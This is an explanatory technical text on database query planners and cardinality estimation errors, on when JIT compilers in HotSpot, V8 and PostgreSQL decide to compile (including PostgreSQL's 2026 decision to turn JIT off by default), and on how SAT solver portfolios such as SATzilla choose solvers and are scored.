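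Perron, Shang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019), using a newer version of PostgreSQL, the same kind of extra indexes and the most detailed statistics PostgreSQL can collect. When PostgreSQL used its own estimates, 46 of the 113 queries (41%) took more than twice as long as with the true counts, close to the earlier result. Seven queries ran noticeably faster with the wrong estimates, but the whole benchmark took about twice as long, and 20 queries accounted for more than 95% of the difference.

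Since so few queries cause the loss, improving the average estimate may not help much. Perron and colleagues gave the planner perfect row counts for joins of up to three tables and left it to estimate the larger joins. The benchmark's total running time barely improved until they added perfect counts for joins of four tables. For the most complex queries, the planner makes more than 13,000 estimates, and a single one that is far too low can make a bad plan look like the best.

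Even inaccurate estimates can be better than none. *Analyzing Query Optimizer Performance in the Presence and Absence of Cardinality Estimates* (Datta, Tsan and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner that makes no estimates and simply postpones the joins most likely to produce huge results. Without indexes, it did nearly as well as a planner with the true row counts. With indexes and a single thread, it did much worse, and using PostgreSQL's estimates closed a large part of the gap, even though bad estimates also do the most damage in that setting. The gap narrowed as the database used more threads.

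### Are the estimates really to blame?

Bad plans could also come from the planner's cost formula or its search through possible plans. The cost formula seems to matter much less than the row estimates. With the true row counts, Leis and colleagues adjusted PostgreSQL's formula for data held in memory and made the queries 41% faster on average. A very simple formula that only counts rows made them 34% faster than PostgreSQL's own, which takes up more than 4,000 lines of code. By comparison, wrong row counts had slowed some queries by a factor of more than 100.

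The evidence on the search is less clear, partly because the 2015 paper reported wrong numbers. In the longer version, *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass*, Leis and colleagues attribute the errors to a data-handling mistake, give corrected figures and say that the qualitative conclusions are largely unaffected. The figures are calculated costs, because the researchers could not run thousands of slow plans to time them.

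Some of the corrections are very large. With the extra indexes, the corrected worst case for a full search using PostgreSQL's estimates is a plan 35.3 times as costly as the best one, down from 186,367 times. For a search restricted to left-deep plans but using the true row counts, the corrected worst case is 1,252 times, up from 4.5.

In the retrospective, Leis and colleagues still hold that widening the search helps much less than improving the estimates. The corrected figures support this only with a qualification, because with the extra indexes, restricting the search to left-deep plans hurt the median query more than faulty estimates did. The restriction raised that query's cost to 1.94 times the minimum even with perfect row counts, while a full search with PostgreSQL's faulty estimates raised it to 1.42 times.

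The reason is that "left-deep" has a narrower meaning in these tests than the one given earlier. A hash join must also build its lookup structure from the result so far, even if the new table is smaller. When the planner could add one table at a time and use either input for the lookup structure, its worst plan had only 1.88 times the minimum cost. So a planner can safely ignore most bushy plans, but some other restrictions on which plans it considers are as harmful as bad estimates.

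### The lowest estimate is usually too low

Even if a planner's estimates were right on average, the plan it picked would tend to perform worse than estimated, because the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too favourable. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose two plans would each take 10 seconds, and the planner independently estimates each at either 5 or 15 seconds, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lower estimate, which is 5 seconds unless both are 15. Both are 15 a quarter of the time, so the average estimate for the chosen plan is 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 15 = 7.5 seconds, although the plan will take 10.

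With n such plans, the average estimate for the chosen one is 5 + 10/2ⁿ seconds. For ten plans this is about 5.01 seconds, just over half the real time. Adding plans gives the planner more chances to find an estimate that is too low, even though the individual estimates are no worse.

In this example the choice of plan doesn't matter, since all the plans are equally good. But if we add an eleventh plan that takes 8 seconds, and the planner's estimate for it is exact, the planner will choose it only if all ten of the other estimates come out at 15, which happens once in 1,024 times. Otherwise it picks a 10-second plan that it estimates will take 5.

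Smith and Winkler recommend the usual remedy, which is to move each estimate towards a typical value before comparing them, and to move the unreliable ones furthest. In the example, the ten rough estimates contain no information about which plan is faster. A planner that adjusted for this would treat them all as 10 seconds and choose the plan that takes 8. Leis and colleagues suggest a related approach for databases, in which planners account for the range of possible row counts and avoid plans that look slightly faster but could be extremely slow.

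Real planners are worse off than the one in the example if their estimates are already too low, as they were on the film data. Leis and colleagues also found that giving a planner more choice widened the gap between the plans it chose and the best ones. As they added indexes one at a time, the average cost of PostgreSQL's plans rose from 13% above the minimum to 2.2 times the minimum. The curse may explain part of the wider gap. But the extra indexes also lowered the minimum and, on the whole, the cost of the chosen plans.

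### Fleeing from knowledge to ignorance

A database counts rows anyway as it runs a query, so it could save the counts to help the planner correct its mistakes. IBM tried this in the early 2000s with its Learning Optimizer (LEO) project. The researchers found that accurate information about only some plans could lead the planner to choose worse ones.

To see how, suppose that a database has three plans for a query and underestimates the running time of all of them:

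| Plan | Estimated time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| B | 3 seconds | 90 seconds |
| C | 5 seconds | 12 seconds |

The planner starts with A, which takes 20 seconds, and the database corrects its estimate for A. B now has the lowest estimate, 3 seconds, so the planner runs it next, but it takes 90. The planner tries C on the third run and keeps using it, because its 12 seconds is less than the corrected estimates for A and B. The user who complained about the first run has to wait much longer for the second.

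The planner favours the plans it has the least information about, because its estimates for them are too low. Markl, Megiddo and colleagues called this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance" in *Consistently Estimating the Selectivity of Conjuncts of Predicates* (2005).

If every estimate is too low and the data stays the same, the process ends with the best plan. The planner settles on a plan only when its actual time is below the estimates for all the untried plans, whose actual times must be higher still. But it may run a great many bad plans first. Overestimates can keep the planner from trying a good plan. If the database had a fourth plan that took 4 seconds but had an estimate of 15, the planner would never try it.

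Real feedback is somewhat more efficient than this, since a row count for one intermediate result can correct the estimates for every plan that uses it. But it also leaves the planner with a mix of accurate counts and rough guesses, which Markl and colleagues showed causes other problems.

In the paper's example, three conditions hold for 10%, 20% and 25% of a table's rows, respectively. The database also records that the first and second hold together for 5% of the rows, and the first and third for 3%. To estimate how many rows meet all three conditions, the planner could multiply 5% by 25% and get 1.25%, or multiply 3% by 20% and get 0.6%. A planner that used one estimate for some plans and the other for the rest would not be comparing the plans fairly.

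According to Markl and colleagues, planners avoided the contradiction by using one of the two joint figures and ignoring the other. A planner that keeps the 5% has to estimate the first and third conditions as if they were independent, which gives 10% × 25% = 2.5%, even though the database has the correct figure of 3%. A plan that starts with those two conditions then looks slightly better than it is, and with stronger correlations the bias can be large enough to change which plan the planner chooses.

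Markl and colleagues proposed using maximum entropy, which chooses the estimates that fit all the known figures and otherwise assume as little as possible. Here it treats the second and third conditions as independent among the rows that meet the first, so the estimate is 5% × 3% / 10% = 1.5%. In a prototype based on IBM's DB2 database, the method improved row estimates by orders of magnitude. But the retrospective describes it as needing a great deal of computation and being hard to apply to arbitrary joins, which has limited its use.

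Another approach is to correct the plan while the query is running. The database counts the rows as they arrive and replans the rest of the query if the count is too far from the estimate. Perron and colleagues simulated a simple version and reduced the total time for the 20 slowest film queries, including planning time, by 27%, which was most of what perfect row counts would have gained. Like introsort's depth counter, this method keeps the ordinary choice until there is evidence that it has gone wrong.

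### Planners that learn

Since 2015, researchers have applied machine learning to most parts of the planner. Some of the designs that Leis and colleagues describe in the retrospective replace only the row estimates. MSCN learns these estimates from earlier queries and their results, while DeepDB and NeuroCard learn from the data which values tend to occur together.

Other systems learn to choose plans. Neo starts by learning from an existing planner, then builds complete plans itself. Bao keeps the existing planner and learns which hints to give it for each query, such as avoiding a certain kind of join. SkinnerDB experiments with different join orders while the query runs.

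Independent studies have confirmed that learned estimates can be more accurate than traditional ones on the film data and similar benchmarks. But the models take a lot of computation to train and use, handle changing data poorly, and behave in ways that are hard to predict. According to Leis and colleagues, Microsoft tried an adviser similar to Bao in production and reported limited gains. One difficulty was that running-time measurements were noisy and took substantial resources to collect. A query can be slow because the machine was busy, and a system that learns from running times may wrongly attribute the delay to the plan.

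The published gains may also be overstated. Many of these systems were tuned on the same 113 film queries, and a model can learn the peculiarities of a small benchmark without getting better at planning in general. Leis and colleagues hope the much larger SQLStorm benchmark will make such overfitting harder, and say larger benchmarks could also expose the limits of learned planners. They suspect that many of these systems, like LEO, favor plans they have less information about.

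As of 2025, industry had not widely adopted learned planners. A major obstacle is the regression, a query that becomes slower after a change meant to make things faster. For example, a learned planner might halve the time for 95 out of 100 one-second queries but make the other 5 take five seconds each. The total would fall from 100 seconds to 72.5, which would look like a success in a research paper. But few users would notice the half-second saving, and the owners of the five slow queries would complain.

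The measurements on the film data suggest why regressions are hard to avoid. Ordinary planners already do well on more than half the queries, so a new planner has to improve the bad plans without making the good ones worse. Methods that adjust only one part of a plan during execution, such as the order of certain joins, are more widely used. They rely on rows the database has already processed and leave most of the plan unchanged.

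### Sudden slowdowns and other people's queries

A query can become slower even if the planner stays the same, because a small change in an estimate can change the planner's choice. In the example with the car owners, the planner switches from a scan to individual lookups when it estimates that fewer than 5,000 cars match. Suppose that 50,000 cars match and the planner estimates 5,100. It scans the table, which takes 10,000 page fetches and happens to be the right choice. If new statistics lower the estimate to 4,900, perhaps after almost no change in the data, the planner switches to lookups and the query needs 100,000 fetches.

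Even the wording of a query can change the planner's row estimate. Leis and colleagues found that PostgreSQL estimated 3, 9, 128 or 310 rows for one query with two joins, depending only on the order in which they listed the tables and conditions. The true number was 2,600.

A sudden slowdown in one query can affect people who never ran it. Suppose a website sends a query to its database 20 times a second, and each run takes 0.05 seconds on one processor core. The query keeps one core busy on average. If a new plan takes ten times as long, the same traffic needs ten cores. On a server with eight, requests arrive faster than the database can finish them, and the queue keeps growing. Every other query on the server then has to wait, even those with good plans.

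By the four tests set out at the start, these failures mostly waste time and computing resources. A bad plan returns the same answer as a good one unless the planner has a bug that makes supposedly equivalent plans return different rows. The limits on planning still hold, but they don't apply to running the chosen plan, which can take all night unless somebody has set a time limit on the query. The planner can't change its cost formula, but a bad enough estimate makes a terrible plan score well by accident.

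The test for harm elsewhere gives the most worrying result, because a query planner can make a shared database unusable just by choosing how to answer a query. It minimizes the estimated cost of one query at a time, and that estimate doesn't include the delay to other users' queries. Administrators pin a plan or roll back a change to guard against this.

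## How does a just-in-time compiler decide what to compile, and why do people turn it off?

Most just-in-time (JIT) compilers wait until a program has run for a while, then compile the parts that have run most often. This usually makes the program faster, but the program may finish before the compiled code has saved as much time as compiling took. PostgreSQL's JIT compiler instead relies on the query planner's cost estimates, which are made before the database reads any rows. In 2026 the developers turned it off by default because it sometimes made quick queries many times slower.

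### From interpreter to machine code

Java and JavaScript programs usually start in an interpreter, which carries out the program's instructions without translating them into machine code. The program can start at once, but it runs slowly. The runtime, the software that runs the program, counts how often the program calls each function and repeats each loop. When a count reaches a threshold, the runtime treats that code as "hot" and passes it to the JIT compiler, which turns it into machine code for later use. Code that rarely runs stays in the interpreter.

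Yi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs*, describe this cycle in HotSpot, a widely used runtime for Java, and V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. HotSpot has two compilers. C1 works quickly but makes only simple improvements to the code, while C2 takes longer and produces faster code. HotSpot can run a function at any of five levels:

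| Level | Code that runs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Interpreter | Every function at the start |
| 1 | C1 code that collects no statistics | Trivial functions |
| 2 | C1 code that collects limited statistics | Hot functions, when C2 already has a long queue |
| 3 | C1 code that collects detailed statistics | Hot functions on their way to C2 |
| 4 | C2 code | Hot functions with enough statistics |

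HotSpot's engineers chose the rules for moving between levels largely from experience. HotSpot adjusts the thresholds to the length of the queue for C1, so the number of calls that makes a function hot depends on how much other code is waiting. V8 similarly supplements its slower compiler, TurboFan, with two fast ones, Sparkplug and Maglev.

### Guesses and guards

In JavaScript, the plus sign adds numbers and also joins pieces of text, so a compiler can't tell from "a + b" which operation to use. Code that handles every case has to check the types each time. Yi and colleagues give the example of a function that adds two values, which a program calls 100,000 times with small integers. V8's statistics show only small integers, so the compiler uses what engineers call speculation. It assumes that later values will also be small integers and produces code that only adds them.

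The compiled code begins with a guard, which checks that both values are small integers. If the program now calls the function with "Hello " and "world", the guard fails and V8 deoptimizes. It uses records stored with the compiled code to work out what state the interpreter would have been in, then continues from there in slower code, which joins the text into "Hello world". The result stays correct only if the guards cover everything the compiler assumed, and a missing guard can be a security hole as well as a bug.

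Some guards take almost no time. Java programs often check whether a variable is null, meaning that it refers to nothing, before using it. If the variable has never been null, HotSpot can leave out the check. If it later turns out to be null, the operating system sends the runtime a signal, and HotSpot deoptimizes.

Deoptimizing takes time, so a guess has to be right often enough to be worthwhile. If p is the probability that the guess holds, G the time it saves when it does, and D the time lost when it fails, then speculation pays on average when

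p × G > (1 − p) × D.

Suppose a correct guess saves 1 microsecond (µs) and a failed one adds 1,000 µs. For guessing to save time on average, p must be greater than 1,000/1,001, so the guess can fail no more than about once in a thousand calls.

### When does compiling pay?

Yi and colleagues give a similar condition for compiling at all. If a call takes time Tᵢ in the interpreter and T꜀ once compiled, the compiler needs time C, and the program will make N more calls, then compiling pays when

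(Tᵢ − T꜀) × N > C.

Suppose a call takes 10 microseconds (µs) in the interpreter and 1 µs once compiled, and compiling takes 9,000 µs. Each compiled call saves 9 µs, so compiling saves time overall if the program will make more than 1,000 further calls. But the runtime can count only the calls already made, not those still to come.

The runtime can get around this by waiting for 1,000 calls and then compiling. If the program makes N calls in total and N is 1,000 or less, the runtime never compiles, which is the best choice. If N is larger, the first 1,000 calls take 10,000 µs, compiling takes 9,000 µs, and the remaining calls take N − 1,000 µs, for a total of N + 18,000 µs. The best choice would have been to compile before the first call, which would have taken N + 9,000 µs. Waiting therefore never wastes more than 9,000 µs, the time for one compilation.

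The ratio of the total time to the best possible time is highest when the program makes just one call after compilation. The total is then 19,001 µs, which is 1.9 times the best possible 10,001 µs. The ratio falls to about 1.5 at 10,000 calls and below 1.01 at a million. For other timings, the worst ratio is 2 − T꜀/Tᵢ, which is always less than 2.

Any other fixed waiting time has a worse worst case:

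| When the runtime compiles | Unlucky number of calls | Time taken (µs) | Best possible time (µs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 1 | 9,001 | 10 | 900 |
| After 100 calls | 101 | 10,001 | 1,010 | 9.9 |
| After 1,000 calls | 1,001 | 19,001 | 10,001 | 1.9 |
| After 10,000 calls | 10,001 | 109,001 | 19,001 | 5.7 |
| Never | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,009,000 | 9.9 |

Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair, without knowing how many more trips they will take. The guarantee holds whatever the program does next, much as introsort's holds for any list, but the runtime needs a rough idea of how long compiling takes. If compiling took 90 ms instead of 9 and the runtime still compiled after 1,000 calls, the worst case would take about 10 times as long as the best choice.

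The same arithmetic explains why runtimes have several compilers. Suppose a fast compiler takes 1 ms and reduces each call from 10 µs to 3 µs. The program recovers that time after 143 calls. Compiling again with the slow compiler takes 9 ms and saves only another 2 µs per call, so recovering that time takes 4,500 more calls. Most functions should therefore stop at the fast compiler. According to *A Lightweight Method for Generating Multi-Tier JIT Compilation Virtual Machine* (2025), long-running server programs depend more on their eventual top speed than on a quick start, which favours the slow compiler. But collecting the statistics that compiler needs slows the program down at first.

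### Compilers that slow programs down

The calculation assumes that the runtime compiles each function once, but deoptimization can make it compile the same function repeatedly. In one HotSpot bug that Yi and colleagues describe, the compiler made a wrong assumption about a type. Each time the assumption failed, HotSpot discarded the compiled code, returned to the interpreter, and compiled the function again with the same assumption. The loop stopped only when HotSpot reached its recompilation limit. If a function took 9 ms to compile and the limit were 10 compilations, the loop would waste at most 90 ms on compiling.

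A bug in Graal, another JIT compiler for Java, sent the compiler into an infinite loop while it was compiling part of a password-hashing routine, and its thread kept running at full processor use. With an ordinary compiler, which finishes before the program starts, the developer would have noticed that the build never ended, but this fault appeared only after the program was running.

Both cases come from 191 performance bugs that Yi and colleagues collected from two Java compilers, HotSpot and Graal, and two JavaScript engines, V8 and SpiderMonkey. Only seven were mainly about compilation taking too long. Speculation caused 39 of the 86 bugs in the JavaScript engines but only 16 of the 105 in the Java compilers. This fits the fact that Java programs declare their types, which leaves the compiler less to guess.

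Wrong statistics can do as much damage as a wrong assumption. In another HotSpot bug, a counter stayed at zero even though a loop ran many times, so the compiler treated the loop as unimportant and skipped some optimizations. The code ran about 35 times slower than in a test build of the same runtime. The compiler's logic for optimizing the loop was correct, but the runtime had given it bad data, much as a database can give a good planner bad row estimates.

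The compiler's record-keeping can also slow down other parts of the runtime. V8 once kept a list of all the functions it had optimized. Its garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, had to scan the whole list at each minor collection. In programs that created many small functions, the list became very long. One benchmark ran up to 10 times slower than before, and V8's developers removed the list.

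Because Yi and colleagues studied only bugs that developers had fixed, the collection shows how JIT compilers fail but not how often. Performance bugs are also easy to miss because a program's speed, unlike its output, usually has no correct value to check against. The researchers' testing tool generates small random programs, runs each with two different compilers or settings, and looks for large differences in speed. It found 12 new performance bugs in HotSpot and Graal, and developers have confirmed 11 of them.

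### Do programs settle at top speed?

Engineers usually assume that a program warms up while the runtime compiles the code that runs most often, then reaches a steady state at its top speed. When they measure performance, they discard the warm-up timings.

In 2017 a group of researchers published a test of this assumption, which one of them describes in the blog post *More Evidence for Problems in VM Warmup*. They ran six small benchmarks on eight language implementations, for longer and more often than anyone had before. They started each benchmark afresh 30 times on each implementation, and each run repeated the same task 2,000 times. Between runs, their software rebooted the machine and waited for it to return to its starting temperature. They then used a statistical method to find where the timings shifted.

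On a representative Linux machine, 74.7% of the runs reached a steady state at peak speed, 8.7% never reached a steady state, and the rest settled at a speed slower than one they had already reached. Only 43.5% of the pairs of benchmark and implementation settled at peak speed in all 30 runs.

JIT compilers may cause only part of this. The researchers recorded when HotSpot and PyPy, a runtime for Python, were compiling code or reclaiming memory, and many of the odd timings coincided with neither. Even benchmarks written in C, which ran without a JIT compiler, didn't always reach a steady state.

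*Towards effective assessment of steady state performance in Java software* (Traini, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2022) later tested Java alone, but with many more benchmarks. It ran 586 benchmarks from 30 open-source systems 10 times each, for at least five minutes per run, which took about 93 days in total. It found that 89.1% of the runs reached a steady state. Every benchmark did so at least once, but 43.5% did not do so in every run.

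This 43.5% is the share of benchmarks that were inconsistent, whereas the earlier experiment's 43.5% was the share of pairs that behaved well. *More Evidence for Problems in VM Warmup* recalculates the earlier results using the Java study's definition and finds that 32.6% and 34.8% of pairs were inconsistent on two Linux machines. The Java study's figure is higher even though each benchmark had only 10 chances to show inconsistency, compared with 30 in the earlier experiment. However, the earlier figures cover several languages, and the Java study used HotSpot versions that were already old.

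The failures in the Java study were concentrated in certain benchmarks. If 10.9% of runs had failed at random, about 68% of benchmarks (1 − 0.891¹⁰) would have had at least one failure in 10 runs, but only 43.5% did. The share of benchmarks that always reached a steady state ranged from 20% in one system to 95% in another. An engineer can't assume that a program behaves like the average one, or that the next run will be good because the last one was.

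Traini and colleagues also found that developers often misjudge how long warm-up takes. *A Kernel-Based Approach for Accurate Steady-State Detection in Performance Time Series* (2025) points out that discarding a fixed number of early timings doesn't guarantee that warm-up has ended. Testers could remove much of the variation by turning JIT compilation off, but *AI-driven Java Performance Testing* (2024) warns that the results would be unrealistic, because companies typically leave JIT compilation on in production.

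### PostgreSQL's cost thresholds

PostgreSQL's JIT compiler handles two tasks that a query may repeat for every row. One is evaluating expressions, such as a test for whether a price is above 100. The other is tuple deforming, or extracting the columns from a stored row. The compiler uses LLVM, an open-source toolkit for building compilers.

HotSpot waits until a program has called a function many times before compiling it, but PostgreSQL decides whether to compile parts of a query before running it. By default, PostgreSQL compiles if the planner's estimated cost for the whole plan is above 100,000, and also optimizes the compiled code if the estimate is above 500,000. In the planner's usual units, reading a page in sequence counts as 1 and processing a row counts as 0.01.

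Suppose a table has 4,990,000 rows on 49,900 pages. Ignoring smaller charges, PostgreSQL estimates the cost of scanning it as 49,900 + 49,900 = 99,800, so it doesn't compile the query. If an application adds 20,000 rows on 200 new pages, the estimate rises to 100,200 and PostgreSQL starts compiling. The table has grown by only 0.4%, but the query may suddenly take far longer, which engineers call a performance cliff.

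PostgreSQL also doesn't keep compiled code for later queries. If a website sends the same query 20 times a second and the query is over the threshold, PostgreSQL compiles it 20 times a second. HotSpot can make up the time spent on one compilation over millions of calls, whereas PostgreSQL has to make it up within a single query.

The developers knew about some of these problems before the first release. In September 2018, Freund, who had written most of the feature, asked in *Defaulting to jit=on/off for v11* whether to ship it switched on. He warned that it compiled queries too often when the cost estimates were badly wrong. Jonathan Katz had seen it substantially slow down a type of query that would be critical to a working system. The developers considered raising the thresholds, but Tom Lane said it wasn't clear what to change.

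PostgreSQL's developers shipped version 11 with JIT compilation off by default because they thought the feature wasn't quite mature enough (*In v11, disable JIT by default*). They turned it on by default in version 12 so that it would get more testing and users would benefit automatically. It stayed on for about seven years.

### The decision to turn it off

On 30 January 2026, *Change default of jit to off* (Fennema-Nio, 2026) proposed turning JIT compilation off by default again, and reported that a recent developer meeting had strongly favoured this. Several developers replied that they had seen JIT compilation cause trouble for users. Another listed cloud services that had already turned it off, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Many PostgreSQL users had therefore never used the feature, even though it was on by default in PostgreSQL itself.

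Euler Taveira had analysed dozens of cases in which JIT compilation performed badly, but he still opposed the change. He thought it would surprise people who relied on the compiler for long analytical queries, and that turning it on again after improvements would cause more confusion. He preferred to raise the thresholds and improve the documentation. He also expected the developers to get fewer reports of problems with the feature off, and so have less reason to fix them.

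Christoph Berg replied that better documentation wouldn't help people who didn't know JIT compilation was affecting their queries. He had also considered raising the thresholds, but expected the compiler to keep starting when it shouldn't. People who run large analytical queries would usually know they needed JIT compilation and could turn it on.

Pierre Ducroquet thought turning off the whole compiler was excessive. He pointed out that the planner's cost estimate depends roughly on the number of rows and steps in a plan, while compilation time depends on how much code there is to compile, and the benefit depends on how often that code runs. He blamed tuple deforming in particular, because deforming tables with many columns could require a lot of code. He proposed turning off only that part by default, or giving it a much higher threshold.

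Freund disagreed, saying that expressions took up most of the compilation time in nearly all the cases he had examined. He was particularly concerned about partitioned tables, which the database splits into many smaller ones. PostgreSQL often compiles almost the same expression separately for each partition, and each copy may then process only a few rows.

Fennema-Nio tested Ducroquet's proposal on a query with many partitions and few rows in each. Even with tuple deforming excluded from compilation, the query took 40,318 ms with optimized JIT compilation, about 54 times the 743 ms it took without JIT compilation. With JIT compilation but no compiler optimizations, it took 711 ms, compared with 221 ms without JIT compilation. He had built the query as a bad case, so these times don't represent typical queries, but they show that Ducroquet's narrower change would not have removed all the bad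 cases.

The break-even rule suggests why this query performed so badly. Its total estimated cost was high, but each piece of compiled code had little work to do. A runtime that counted how often each expression had run would have left most expressions in the interpreter. PostgreSQL's test used only the total and left out compile time.

Tomas Vondra made the change on 2 April 2026. Vondra (2026), in *jit*, explained that the developers could not reliably estimate how long it would take to compile and optimize a query. A few extra rows could trigger compilation and make a query much slower. Most large installations had already turned just-in-time compilation off. He left open turning it on again if the estimates or the compiler improved.

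The final version of PostgreSQL 19 has JIT compilation off by default because, according to its release notes, the method of estimating costs had proved unreliable (PostgreSQL, 2026).

PostgreSQL's compiler had few choices. It could compile parts of a query or leave them to the interpreter, and it could optimize the compiled code or not. It couldn't raise its thresholds or acquire another machine, and the amount of code in the query limited its work. But these restrictions put no useful limit on time, and users couldn't predict whether a query would take less than a second or 40 seconds.

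The developers could turn the compiler off without first solving this problem because PostgreSQL had kept its interpreter, which returns the same answers. Administrators can use the jit setting to turn the compiler on or off for a whole server, and users can change the setting for their own queries. Sites that run many large analytical queries now have to turn the compiler on themselves.

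## How does a solver portfolio choose a solver?

A solver portfolio usually measures some features of a problem, predicts from past runs how well each of its solvers would do, and runs the one with the best prediction. The choice can save or waste hours, because one solver may finish in seconds on a problem that another can't solve. Some published selectors did worse on average than always running the same solver.

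### The SAT problem

A SAT solver decides whether any combination of true and false values for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, all of which have to hold. For example, the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z" all hold if y and z are true, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding "not y or not z" makes it unsatisfiable, because the first two clauses force y to be true and the last two then require z to be both true and false.

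A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values, about 10³⁰, so no solver can try them all. Good SAT solvers can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, so engineers use them for planning, scheduling, and checking the designs of chips and programs.

Most solvers use one of two methods. A tree-search solver sets one variable at a time, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A local search solver starts with a value for every variable and keeps changing values to satisfy more clauses. Local search is very fast on some satisfiable formulas, but it cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

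*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2008) reports that a run can take weeks on one formula and milliseconds on another of the same size. A tree-search solver that sets an early variable wrongly may have to search everything below that choice before undoing it, and each further variable can double the work. A solver that tries the variables in a different order may avoid the mistake, and so may the original solver with a different random seed, the number that determines its random choices.

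### Why portfolios pay

Suppose that on one formula, a solver takes 10 seconds with half of all random seeds and 10,000 seconds with the other half. A single run takes 5,005 seconds on average. If ten copies with different seeds share one processor equally and at least one has a fast seed, the answer arrives after 100 seconds. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten have slow seeds, in which case the answer takes 100,000 seconds. The average is about 198 seconds, even though most of the work is wasted. With only two copies, the average would be 5,015 seconds, slightly worse than with one.

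Running copies with different seeds helps because they don't all fail together. Ten copies with the same seed would take ten times as long as one. Using different solvers can help in the same way if they are slow on different formulas.

In 1997, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg introduced the term "algorithm portfolio" for a set of algorithms that run in parallel with different shares of processor time. Gomes and Selman developed the idea in papers published in 1997 and 2001. In the 2014 survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, Kotthoff credits them with showing that the best mix of algorithms depends on how many processors are available. Researchers now also use "portfolio" for systems that run only one or a few of their solvers on each problem. SATzilla, which Xu and colleagues built, is the best-known example.

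### How SATzilla chooses

To prepare the 2007 version of SATzilla, Xu and colleagues collected 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions and ran seven solvers on each for up to 1,200 seconds. They trained separate versions for random formulas, handmade puzzles and industrial problems. SATzilla processes each new formula in up to four stages.

The portfolio starts with short runs of two fixed solvers, called pre-solvers, before it analyses the formula. On random formulas, it runs a tree-search solver for 5 seconds and then a local search solver for 2 seconds. The first solved 47.8% of the random formulas in the collection and the second solved 28.8% of the rest, so about 63% were solved before the portfolio had to choose a solver. Xu and colleagues picked this pair partly because the two solvers' run times were almost uncorrelated.

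If the formula is still unsolved, SATzilla computes 48 features. Some are simple counts, such as the number of clauses per variable. Others come from short trial runs, in which SATzilla runs a solver for about a second and records its progress. Computing all the features usually takes about 3 seconds, but it averaged 14 seconds on industrial formulas.

SATzilla then predicts each solver's run time from the features. It has one model per solver, and each predicts the logarithm of the time, because the times vary so widely:

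predicted log time = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φ is a feature or a product of two features. Xu and colleagues set the weights w by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared errors on the training formulas plus a small penalty for large weights.

Some runs reached the 1,200-second limit, so nobody knew how long they would have taken. Xu and colleagues first fitted a model as if each had finished at exactly 1,200 seconds. They then replaced those times with the model's estimates for runs longer than 1,200 seconds, fitted the model again, and repeated this until the estimates settled. SATzilla also estimates the probability that the formula is satisfiable and uses it to combine two models, one trained on satisfiable formulas and one on unsatisfiable ones. Its predictions of satisfiability were correct for 94% of random formulas.

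Finally, SATzilla runs the solver with the lowest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

When a formula's features take too long to compute, SATzilla skips the predictions and runs a backup solver, the one that did best on such formulas in training. The limit was 60 seconds, and 19% of the industrial formulas exceeded it.

Xu and colleagues tested every subset of their seven solvers and found that a subset of three worked best for random formulas. Dropping a solver can help because the predictions are imperfect, and having fewer options weakens the optimizer's curse.

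### Competition results

In the 2007 SAT Competition, SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze against more than 30 solvers. In the developers' own tests on formulas of all three kinds, it took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 seconds for its best component solver. The advantage was smallest on industrial formulas, where the average time fell by about 23%.

By 2012 the developers had replaced the run-time models with a vote. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (Tornede, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which dates from 2011. For every pair of solvers, a classifier predicts which will do better, and the solver with the most votes runs. A portfolio of 31 solvers needs 465 such classifiers. In training, picking the slower solver counts for much more when it would lose 800 seconds than when it would lose 2, so the classifiers are fitted mainly to the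 formulas where the choice matters.

Each main track of SAT Challenge 2012 had 600 formulas and a limit of 900 seconds per formula. The table, from the contest's *Results* (2012), shows how many formulas each solver solved. The virtual best solver is an imaginary solver that picks the fastest entrant for each formula. Ppfolio2012 is a portfolio that divides the time among a fixed set of solvers without making predictions.

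| Track | SATzilla2012 | Best single solver entered | ppfolio2012 | Virtual best solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 531 | 475 | 423 | 568 |
| Hard combinatorial | 476 | 367 | 422 | 529 |
| Random | 321 | 423 | 253 | 558 |

SATzilla won easily on the first two tracks but lost the third to CCASat, a local search solver. Either SATzilla did not contain CCASat or it chose CCASat too rarely. A selector cannot solve a formula that none of its component solvers can solve, so a new solver can beat it.

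It is also unclear how much of SATzilla's success came from its predictions. *A Preliminary Evaluation of Machine Learning in Algorithm Selection for Search Problems* (Kotthoff, Gent and Miguel, 2011) tested the 2009 version without its pre-solvers. On two of three data sets, SATzilla did significantly worse than always running the solver that was most often the fastest in training, even though it had trained on at least some of the test formulas. However, the paper counted a time-out only as the rest of the time limit, a smaller penalty than in most later tests. The result also predates the voting method, but it suggests that the pre-solvers contributed a lot.

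### Measuring a selector

Researchers usually score run times with PAR10, a penalized average that counts each unsolved problem as ten times the time limit. They compare a selector's PAR10 with the scores of the single best solver and the virtual best solver. The single best solver does best on average across the training problems, and its score is what a user could get without selection. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical selector that always chooses perfectly and spends no time choosing, so its score is the lowest that selection could achieve.

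Suppose there are three problems and two solvers, A and B, and the limit is 1,000 seconds. A selector takes 5 seconds to compute features for each problem, then picks A for the first and third problems and B for the second.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | PAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 10 s | time-out | 500 s | 3,503.3 |
| Solver B | time-out | 20 s | 400 s | 3,473.3 |
| Virtual best | 10 s | 20 s | 400 s | 143.3 |
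| Selector | 15 s | 25 s | 505 s | 181.7 |

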